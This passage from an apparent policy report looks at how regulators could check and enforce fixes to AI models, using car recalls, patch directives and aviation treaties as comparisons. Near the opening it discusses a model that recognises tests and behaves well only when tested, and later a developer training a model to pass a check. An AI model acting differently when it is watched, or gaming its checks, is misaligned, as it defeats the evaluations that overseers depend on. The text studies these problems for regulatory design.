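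If a model recognised half of the regulator's 1,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 500 would be evidence about its normal behaviour. If it passed them all, the regulator could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.6%. If it recognised every test, a clean result would give no evidence about its normal behaviour. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. They can also check samples of what the model does after release, when there is no test to recognise.

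### Three separate checks

A regulator has to establish separately whether the reported fault is gone, whether close variants of it are gone, and whether anything else became worse, because a fix can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

| Check | Test set | Access | Who should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fault | The original examples, plus new ones of the same kind that the developer has not seen | The old and new versions, with the safeguards that customers get | Whoever reported the fault, or a government laboratory |
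| Close variants | New attacks or situations that testers devise after studying the fix | Many attempts without account suspensions, and details of how the fix works | Outside specialists with nothing to gain from a pass |
| Side effects | All earlier tests, harmless requests and a sample of real use | Both versions, past results and usage records | The developer, if the regulator chooses some tests and sees the raw results |

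The original examples are a weak test of whether the reported fault is fixed, because the developer may have trained the model on them. The regulator needs to test with new examples and run them on the old version too. If the old version fails only 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 100 tests will show no failures even if the developer changed nothing.

A fixed set of tests won't work for long against variants of an attack, because developers can train on it and attackers will try something else. A regulator could instead measure how much effort it takes to break the system, as FAR.AI did with its cost figures. If a skilled team broke the old version in a day and could not break the new one in a month, the fix has made attacks harder, although the regulator still wouldn't know how often the new version fails. Testers should know how the fix works, because attackers will eventually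 find out.

Finding side effects takes many tests because the regulator is looking for a small difference between two versions. It would need about 2,300 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with the same probability. Testing many abilities also produces false alarms. If a regulator checked 200 unrelated abilities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten would appear to have changed even if none had. The regulator would have to retest those ten on new questions before blaming the fix.

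### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Recalls of driving software offer some field evidence on all three checks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, oversees fixes that manufacturers send over the internet to cars driven partly by neural networks.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars equipped with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA said it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

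Tesla's remedy had five parts. It enlarged the warnings on two models and checked the driver's attention more strictly both just after Autopilot started and near traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. A driver who nudged the wheel could also switch off the automatic steering by accident and not notice, because the car kept its speed. Tesla offered a setting that made the nudge switch off the speed control too, so that the car slowed down.

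NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* records that the agency closed its original investigation because of the recall and at the same time opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It did so in April 2024, a little over four months after Tesla filed the recall. The agency set out its doubts in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Its preliminary analysis found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy.
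- In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when the warnings to the driver began, before and after the update.
- The setting against accidental steering changes was off by default in cars that received the update, and a driver could change it while driving.
- Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks.
- Tesla had released other updates for related kinds of crash, including skids on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

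Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. The camera tests support him, at least for cars with a covered camera. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence because we don't know how many the same cars would have had over that distance without the update. If they would have had 40, the update halved the number of crashes, but if they would have had ten, the number doubled.

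NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each new update would prevent, and how many it had prevented. A prediction is useful because the manufacturer cannot later redefine success to match the results. Comparing the two groups of cars would still need some care, because owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

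By January 2026, Tesla had installed the remedy on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows only that those cars have the new software, which includes a setting that drivers may have left off. If the remedy were a replacement part with a known record, the same figure would be nearly enough to show that the fix worked.

NHTSA can check a fix more easily when owners notice the fault and complain. According to The EV Report, it closed an investigation into Tesla's power steering after a software update was followed by a drop in complaints, and promised to keep monitoring. In April 2026, it closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone, citing Tesla's updates and the small number of minor incidents. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*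 reports the agency's caveat that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists. Falling complaints would be poor evidence that a jailbreak no longer works, because a criminal who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to complain.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, introduced a fault with an update and then had trouble showing that another update had removed it. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The interaction between the two could cause the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

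*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives the company's chronology. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October after such events became more frequent. Waymo validated a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized remaining stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. In December, the company decided to issue a formal recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

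NHTSA had been investigating since 17 October because of a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A Waymo car had come out of a side street and turned across the front of a stopped school bus, near children who were getting off. The Austin school district alone counted 19 violations. Waymo counted 12, perhaps partly because it included only citations that it traced to one behaviour. Defining the fault narrowly like this makes it easier for a fix to pass a regulator's check.

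On 5 November, Waymo assured the school district that it had updated the software, but the district reported five violations after that, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that doesn't explain later incidents. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a bus with its stop arm out, according to Education Week (2026). The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

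The case of 12 January shows why close variants of a failure need their own check. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Waymo had changed how its software ranked two priorities. A test of that ranking alone could have passed the update without revealing that a remote assistant's mistake could still lead to the same violation.

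In November 2026, nearly a year after Waymo finished installing the update, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus violations happened after the remedy was supposedly in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that one aim of the inquiry is to determine their causes, which the agency has not yet done. Some may come from the original fault and others from new ones.

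Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is stronger evidence if its cars encountered many stopped school buses. If they had 10,000 encounters and no violations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the violation rate, but with 300 encounters the limit is 1%. Encounters also fall when schools close for the summer, and a car can illegally pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. In December 2025, NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to turn a count of violations into a rate.

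To check whether the update worked, NHTSA needs Waymo's own rate of passing stopped school buses before and after it. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year according to a survey-based figure in Education Week, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo. Comparing Waymo with human drivers helps in judging how urgent the fault was, and Waymo's safety board considered that comparison before ordering the recall, but it cannot show whether the update worked.

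Waymo handled a later fault more cautiously. After problems around construction zones in 2026, it stopped driving on freeways until it could identify the cause. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). For a fault on flooded roads, NHTSA (2026) describes tighter weather limits as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one. Lifting a restriction in stages limits the harm if the fix is inadequate and gives the regulator time to look at the first results.

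### Why language models are harder to check

Both recalls show that a manufacturer can install a fix almost everywhere and still leave the regulator unsure whether it works. They are less useful for showing how a regulator could check a fix to a language model. Anyone at the roadside can see a car pass a school bus with its stop arm out, and Austin's school buses carry cameras, so the district could collect evidence from ordinary traffic without Waymo's help. But chatbot conversations are private, and the developer holds most of the records.

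The law also defines a school-bus violation fairly clearly, whereas an expert may have to decide whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous. A car that has safely encountered 10,000 school buses will probably do about as well with the next thousand on similar streets, but a model's past results are less predictive because attackers look for new weaknesses.

Fixes to language models are easier to test before release than fixes to self-driving cars. A developer can send the same 10,000 requests to the old and new versions overnight, while Waymo has to simulate school buses or wait for its cars to encounter them. A regulator could therefore demand much better pre-release comparisons from an AI developer than from a carmaker. But unless the developer shared its records, the regulator would have worse evidence of how the fix performed after release than it would for a car.

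### What outside auditors could see

NHTSA can compel companies to share their records. In its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it, and an explanation of the car's decisions. It also asked for related test results, even in draft, and for every relevant change made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

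Outside testers of AI models usually depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish.

Under one proposal, independent auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, and records of the company's computing use and safety decisions. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would choose their own measures of success instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions.

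The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

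A level 1 audit could probably establish whether a retrained model refuses the requests that the auditors try. With the deeper access of level 2, auditors might also find out whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, or ran the tests several times and reported only the best result. Neither level would reveal an attack that nobody has thought of.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, for example when the developer retrains the model. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes between reviews. Such monitoring should detect a change like Tesla's adjustment to its attention check.

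Independence is harder to secure if the developer pays the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next time. The proposal would standardise auditors' contracts, impose a waiting period on anyone moving between an auditor and a developer, and make auditors disclose financial ties. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain business from mandatory audits, but the proposal also includes a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

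## Who would have to comply, and could an order reach every copy?

After checking a fix, a regulator still has to get it to the people who use the model. This is fairly easy in aviation because every aircraft in legal service carries a registration mark that leads to a named owner, so the FAA knows where to send an emergency directive. The operator must have the work done, and an inspector can visit the aircraft, ask for its records and ground it. AI models have no such register. A developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user within hours, but nobody knows how many copies exist of a model whose weights have been published.

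### Four ways of supplying a model

| How users get the model | Who holds the weights | Who can correct it | Evidence of compliance | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once | Tests of the live service and the developer's version records | Products built around the old behaviour |
| Resale through a cloud company | Usually the cloud company, on its servers | The developer supplies the correction and the cloud company installs it | Confirmation from each cloud company and tests of each service | The same products, on different dates |
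| A customer fixed to one version | The developer or the cloud company | Whichever company runs that version | Records showing that requests to the old version have stopped | Products that the customer tested only with that version |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Each holder separately | Only the holder's word, in most cases | Custom versions trained from the old weights |

A developer that hosts its own model can limit requests, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The regulator has to deal with only one company. Users have no say in these changes, and software that relied on the old model's style of answer may suddenly stop working.

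When cloud companies resell a model, an order that names only the developer could miss the copies on their servers. A new classifier on the developer's service does not automatically screen requests that go through a cloud company. The regulator would need a reply from every reseller. In September 2025, the US government ordered its agencies to fix certain Cisco firewalls. FedRAMP (2025), the government's programme for approving cloud services, then told agencies to assume that a cloud provider was unaffected if it had not responded. That saves paperwork, but agencies cannot tell a provider that missed the message from one that checked its equipment and found nothing wrong.

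Some customers stay on one dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a hospital has tested a version on 5,000 sets of patient notes and uses it to write summaries. If a regulator orders a retrained version because a jailbreak gets the model to help with hacking, the hospital must repeat its tests or rely on a model it hasn't checked. The switch could put patients at more risk in order to remove a danger that hardly exists in that hospital. Adding a classifier to block the jailbreak would disrupt the hospital less because the model's weights would stay the same. Retraining the original model also wouldn't fix the fine-tuned versions that the developer had already made from it for paying customers.

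### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all these controls over the copies people download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nobody can roll back every copy and that the developer cannot guarantee users will adopt an update. The developer can publish a safeguard classifier with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that anyone who has the model can easily disable such tools. The remedy Anthropic used for Fable 5 would therefore work on a published model only for users who chose to keep it.

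People also change the models they download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by training, compressing or otherwise adapting another model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing them. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants there, many from outside developers. An order covering the whole family would apply to 147 models on that site alone, but IBM could correct only its own.

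Some faults are more likely than others to persist in a model's descendants. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over them. If the original model can find software vulnerabilities, a descendant fine-tuned to write recipes probably still can. It is harder to predict whether a descendant will keep a weakness in refusing dangerous requests, because further training can strengthen or remove refusals. Aviation directives also apply to modified aircraft, and a similar rule for AI would require a descendant's owner to show that the fault was gone.

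Someone would first have to find the models derived from the original. A regulator can identify an exact copy of a file by calculating a short code from its contents, but compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the code. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test which of several candidate models a given model descends from. Its test cases came from models whose Hugging Face pages name their base model, and anyone trying to avoid an order would omit that information. Developers can also build identifying signals into a model or its answers, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that these are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

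Withdrawn models often remain available on other sites. The most detailed counts cover image models made for sexual content and other uses that hosting sites prohibit or restrict, so they reflect the behavior of people with a strong motive to keep copies. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 such models on eight sites, counting versions and copies separately. The sites themselves had mirrored about 41% of them elsewhere. In April 2025, a day after the large hosting site Civitai tightened its rules, many of these models moved to CivArchive, which publishes no content policy. The original sites had banned about 12% of the harmful models on CivArchive, or roughly 1,000.

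*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) gives a much higher figure for models that users of the forum 4chan shared through one archive. The original site had deleted 63% of them at least once, but they could still be downloaded. The two figures are compatible because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original no longer works. For language models, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that models stripped of their safety training had each been repackaged by users 2.4 times on average, so copies remain after the original is removed.

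Open-weight models also limit how long an order on a closed model can hold back a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If a regulator restricts a closed model because of a skill that no other model has, an open model might have the same skill within a year, and no order could then withdraw that open model. But the estimate rests on general benchmarks, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

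### What openness offers in return

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model lets many more people find and repair its faults. Few researchers could afford to build such a model themselves. Even *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes publishing the most capable models, counts independent auditing and reproducible research among the benefits of openness. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that others first developed on open ones. Anthropic also used small open-weight models to develop fixes in its experiments with automated researchers.

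This is a good argument about finding faults and developing fixes, but a much weaker one about getting those fixes installed, because people who are free to fix a model can also choose not to.

A regulator could still give orders to the companies that most users depend on. It could require hosting sites to remove the faulty version, put warnings on its known descendants and notify account holders who had downloaded it. It could require companies that run open models for paying customers to install the correction, just as a developer would. There may be few such companies. Wang and colleagues found only two that offered the harmful image models in their study as an online service, but those two offered 3,930 of them. The regulator could also require banks, hospitals and other large users to find their copies and either update them or stop using them.

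According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main sites significantly hinders casual malicious users, but determined ones can find it elsewhere. Orders to fix a model would therefore work best for faults that hurt the user, such as an agent that deletes files, because most users would want the correction. They would be least effective against deliberate misuse, where the person holding the copy wants to keep the fault.

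### CISA's orders to patch software

US government agencies already receive orders to correct software they did not write. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding operational directives to more than 100 civilian agencies. The latest, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), excludes national security systems and some systems run by the military and intelligence agencies. It does not bind private companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) says the directive does not apply to contractors either, although agencies must review their contracts with them. FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 for cloud companies that sell to the government.

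The directives rely on a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which CISA started in 2021. CISA adds a flaw to the list when it has evidence that attackers are exploiting it. Failed attempts count too, as Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. Federal deadlines for fixing flaws used to average two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

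Under the June 2026 directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies have three days if the answers are the worst on all four, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Federal News Network, however, reports that the worst answers on three of the four are enough. At one agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

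These questions are much easier to answer than those in the FAA's risk formula, because they don't require estimating how many people a flaw will kill. The deadline may still be too short. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it.

The evidence on compliance is incomplete. The Record reported a CISA official's claim that agencies had fixed over 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years, and that the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Agencies did this even though the 2021 directive did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations in general do worse. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year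 before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Binding orders probably help, but the official's figures are several years older than Verizon's and measure something different.

Agencies can also believe they have complied when they haven't. After the Cisco order of September 2025, CISA found that agencies had reported some devices as "patched" after updating them to a version that was still vulnerable, according to The Record. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* says that multiple organisations had made this mistake.

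An early test of the new directive came in October 2026, when researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that up to 70% of websites use. The flaws let an attacker take control of some servers without a password. PHP's maintainers released a fix on 21 October. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, CISA listed the flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them. It is unclear how many federal systems use PHP, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well agencies complied.

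By 30 October, 12.4 million online services worldwide had moved to a safe version and 29.6 million had not, according to scans by the security company Censys reported in Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is about 30% in nine days. The true share was probably higher, because many servers hide their version number and some suppliers fix the flaw without changing the number. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* describes how people whose websites ran on shared servers had to wait for their hosting company to apply the fix. About three weeks after the fix was released, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, largely because the flaws were hard to exploit.

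About 24 million of the services at risk ran versions that PHP's maintainers no longer supported. The maintainers made an exception and published fixes for three of these versions, but not for older ones, and users had to add the fixes to the source code by hand. CISA advised anyone who could not update to take the system offline, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

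Old open-weight models would raise the same difficulty. A developer may not want to retrain a model it published three years ago, or may have gone out of business. Users would have another reason to delay updating, because a retrained model may answer every request a little differently, whereas a website works much as before after a PHP fix.

### Orders that cross borders

CISA can issue orders only within the US government, and a national AI regulator would have limited power abroad. Countries deal with this problem in aviation through the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which more than 50 countries negotiated in 1944. The convention allows an aircraft to be registered in only one country at a time, and that country issues its airworthiness certificate. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets common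 standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Those standards require the country where an aircraft was designed to send its mandatory safety information to the countries where aircraft of that design are registered. Each country of registration must then adopt the information or assess it and take appropriate action.

No treaty assigns AI models a country of design or requires other governments to act on that country's orders. The Fable 5 order could reach users worldwide because Anthropic held the weights. A European order could take a model off the EU market while it stayed on sale in Brazil.

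Open weights make it harder still to decide which country is responsible. Suppose a French company fine-tunes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an American company hosts the result, and a Brazilian bank uses it. If the model has a fault, China and France could each treat it as the other's responsibility. In aviation, a company that designs a major modification needs approval for it, so some regulator is already responsible for the change. Fine-tuned models need no such approval.

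In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei backed a "global standards body" for AI, and Bill Gates called for a new global organisation. At the UN General Assembly that September, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting.

Advocates of an "ICAO for AI" want to repeat the 1944 compromise on aviation. The United States wanted open competition between airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never settled that dispute and left landing rights to deals between individual countries, but they agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licences. An AI version would set shared safety rules, while smaller groups of countries bargained over export controls and access to computing power. Companies could report incidents and near misses honestly without fear of being penalised for it. OpenAI's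 leaders have suggested a stronger body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

ICAO is the better model for corrective orders because its rules specify who informs whom about a fault and what the other countries must do next. But safety is harder to separate from rivalry in AI than in aviation. Grounding the Elixir gave no country a military advantage, whereas the Fable 5 order was explicitly about foreign military intelligence. A government that received such an order from a rival could reasonably suspect the motive and might refuse to withdraw a model its own companies had built. Countries could more easily agree to notify one another of faults and share test results, while each regulator decided what to order. Aviation regulators have that freedom too, and they used it to ground the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

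## What would a workable corrective directive for AI contain?

A regulator needs the legal power to order a fix, and a form of order that developers can follow and outsiders can check. In 2026, developers and politicians published many proposals for AI safety laws. Several would let a government stop a dangerous model, but they contain little on how to correct a fault in a model that people already use.

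### Who could stop a model after release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for a regulator like the FAA that could have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails safety tests. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside the essay in June, lists three possible remedies. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. The ban on further releases comes closest to a corrective order, but the developer could keep selling the faulty model in the meantime.

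Anthropic also offers several optional safeguards against overreach. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency would need either a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation, or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The FAA has no such restriction. If a government laboratory discovered a serious jailbreak a month after an evaluator had cleared the model, the agency might have to wait for the evaluator to revise its finding.

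Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill, which it was showing to members of Congress by October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a power to block unsafe models.

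California's government proposed a faster procedure in November. State officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The least restrictive measure could be narrower than a shutdown, such as switching off one tool. The state legislature would have to approve the plan.

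Other proposals focus on the period before release. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but developers would decide whether to release the models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would create hazard levels, each with matching safeguards, and would station federal examiners inside AI companies, but it includes no express power to order a correction after release. The 2024 *Certified Safe* scheme would require a regulator's approval before a large training run and again before deployment, followed by monitoring.

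Reviews before release could delay a repair. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days to review a model before its release and again after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If retraining counted as a substantial modification, users might have to keep the faulty version for up to 60 days after the developer had a fix.

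The thresholds for stopping a model are also very high by aviation standards. The FAA's guideline for a large airliner is three expected deaths over the remaining life of the whole fleet. A model that wiped patient records at a dozen hospitals would probably not meet the threshold in Anthropic's bill.

### An invented directive

The order below concerns a fault of that kind. The model, developer and numbers are invented. "Larch 3.1" is a hosted model that does office tasks, and its developer supplies a tool that lets the model manage customers' files.

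| Field | Text of the invented order |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | Larch 3.1 and every fine-tuned version of it, on the developer's service and at two cloud companies |
| Finding and evidence | If a clean-up task fails partway, the model sometimes deletes files outside the folder the user chose. Customers reported 14 cases, two of them at hospitals. A government laboratory saw the fault in 230 of 10,000 test tasks, compared with 3 in 10,000 for Larch 3.0. |
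| Interim limit | Within 48 hours, the file tool must move files to a recoverable store for 90 days instead of deleting them. Any company that cannot arrange this must switch the tool off. |
| Required result | Wrongful deletions in fewer than 0.1% of clean-up tasks, with 95% confidence |
| Deadline | 60 days |
| Test for the fault | The laboratory runs 10,000 new tasks that the developer has not seen. The model passes with four failures or fewer. |
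| Tests for regressions | The developer repeats its earlier tests on both versions. It must show that success on ordinary tasks has fallen by no more than two percentage points. |
| Alternative methods | Return to Larch 3.0, or any other method that the regulator accepts as achieving the required result |
| Return to service | Each company may lift the interim limit for 5% of customers after the model passes, and for everyone a week later if no new fault appears. Nobody may put Larch 3.1 back into use with permanent deletion. |
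| Later review | The developer reports the rate of wrongful deletions monthly for six months. The regulator takes public comments for 45 days. The interim limit lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it with reasons. |

The interim limit is the most urgent part. If customers give the model 20,000 clean-up tasks a day, a failure rate of 2.3% means about 460 wrongful deletions a day, or 27,600 by the 60-day deadline. A recoverable store works even if nobody notices the fault, as does switching a 787 off and on. It also makes the deadline defensible, since most customers could get their files back. If the regulator had instead required users to confirm each deletion, many would have clicked "yes" without reading. Like the 2018 directive on the 737 MAX, that requirement would have relied on people reacting correctly.

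The limit of four failures follows from the required result. A version that still failed in 0.1% of tasks would average ten failures in 10,000 tasks and have about a 3% chance of four or fewer. A version as good as Larch 3.0 would pass about four times in five. A developer that submitted the version with the 0.1% failure rate ten times would have a 26% chance of passing at least once, so the laboratory should record every attempt and publish the number of attempts. A computer can grade these tests by comparing the files before and after each task. For a fault that only experts can judge, such as dangerous biological advice, the regulator would have to accept a smaller test and a less certain result.

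The regression test requires the developer to show that any loss is small, so using fewer tasks makes it harder to pass, whereas a small test made passing easier in the experiments with automated researchers. If both versions complete about 90% of ordinary tasks, running 5,000 tasks on each would measure the difference to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is precise enough for a limit of two points.

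The order doesn't require the developer to retrain the model. A rule such as "fine-tune on 2,000 examples of careful file handling" would be easy to check, but the developer could obey it and still have a model that deletes the wrong files. Nobody can reliably predict what a given course of training will do to a model, and the regulator knows less about this model than its developer does. Changing the file tool might work better than any training. A prescribed method would also become outdated, as EASA's first A320 order did because it named only one acceptable software version.

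Amodei reports a related problem with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He warns that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort. He stands to benefit from flexible rules, but the warning is plausible because he is criticizing his own company's policy.

Requiring a result has a weakness too, since a developer may train the model to pass the test rather than to handle files carefully. The laboratory therefore chooses new tasks, and the developer keeps reporting on real use for six months. The interim limit does prescribe a method, a simple technical block, because it has to work within 48 hours and the regulator can check immediately that it is in place.

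### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices before manufacturers make them. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another application.

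The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes each planned change in enough detail to test it. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed pass marks and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a version that misses a pass mark.

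Suppose a device detects strokes in brain scans but performs poorly on images from a new scanner. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain it on those images, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans not used in training and raises no more false alarms than before. The FDA would have approved the purpose, the data and the test, but not the particular weights the retraining produces.

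General-purpose models have no comparable intended use. Nobody could list every task that a chatbot's update might affect, so a plan for the whole model would either cover very little or promise too much. A plan could work for narrower changes:

- **Safeguard classifiers.** The developer could train the classifier on newly reported attacks if it caught at least as many known attacks as before and blocked no more than an agreed share of harmless requests.
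- **Tool permissions.** The developer could add confirmations or remove a permission at any time, but would need a review before giving the model more power.
- **Small retraining runs against a known fault.** The developer could release the new weights after passing agreed tests for the fault and for regressions, first to a small share of users.

Such a plan would not cover a new base model, a new tool that can spend money, or training meant to improve the model's hacking skills. It would be most useful for urgent repairs, because the regulator and the developer wouldn't have to negotiate the tests and margins during an emergency. Congress could also exempt updates made under an approved plan from the second review in the American AI Security Act.

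A plan catches only the side effects that someone thought to test for. The sycophantic GPT-4o update might well have passed such tests. The regulator would therefore need the right to add tests after each new kind of regression.

### Staff and evidence

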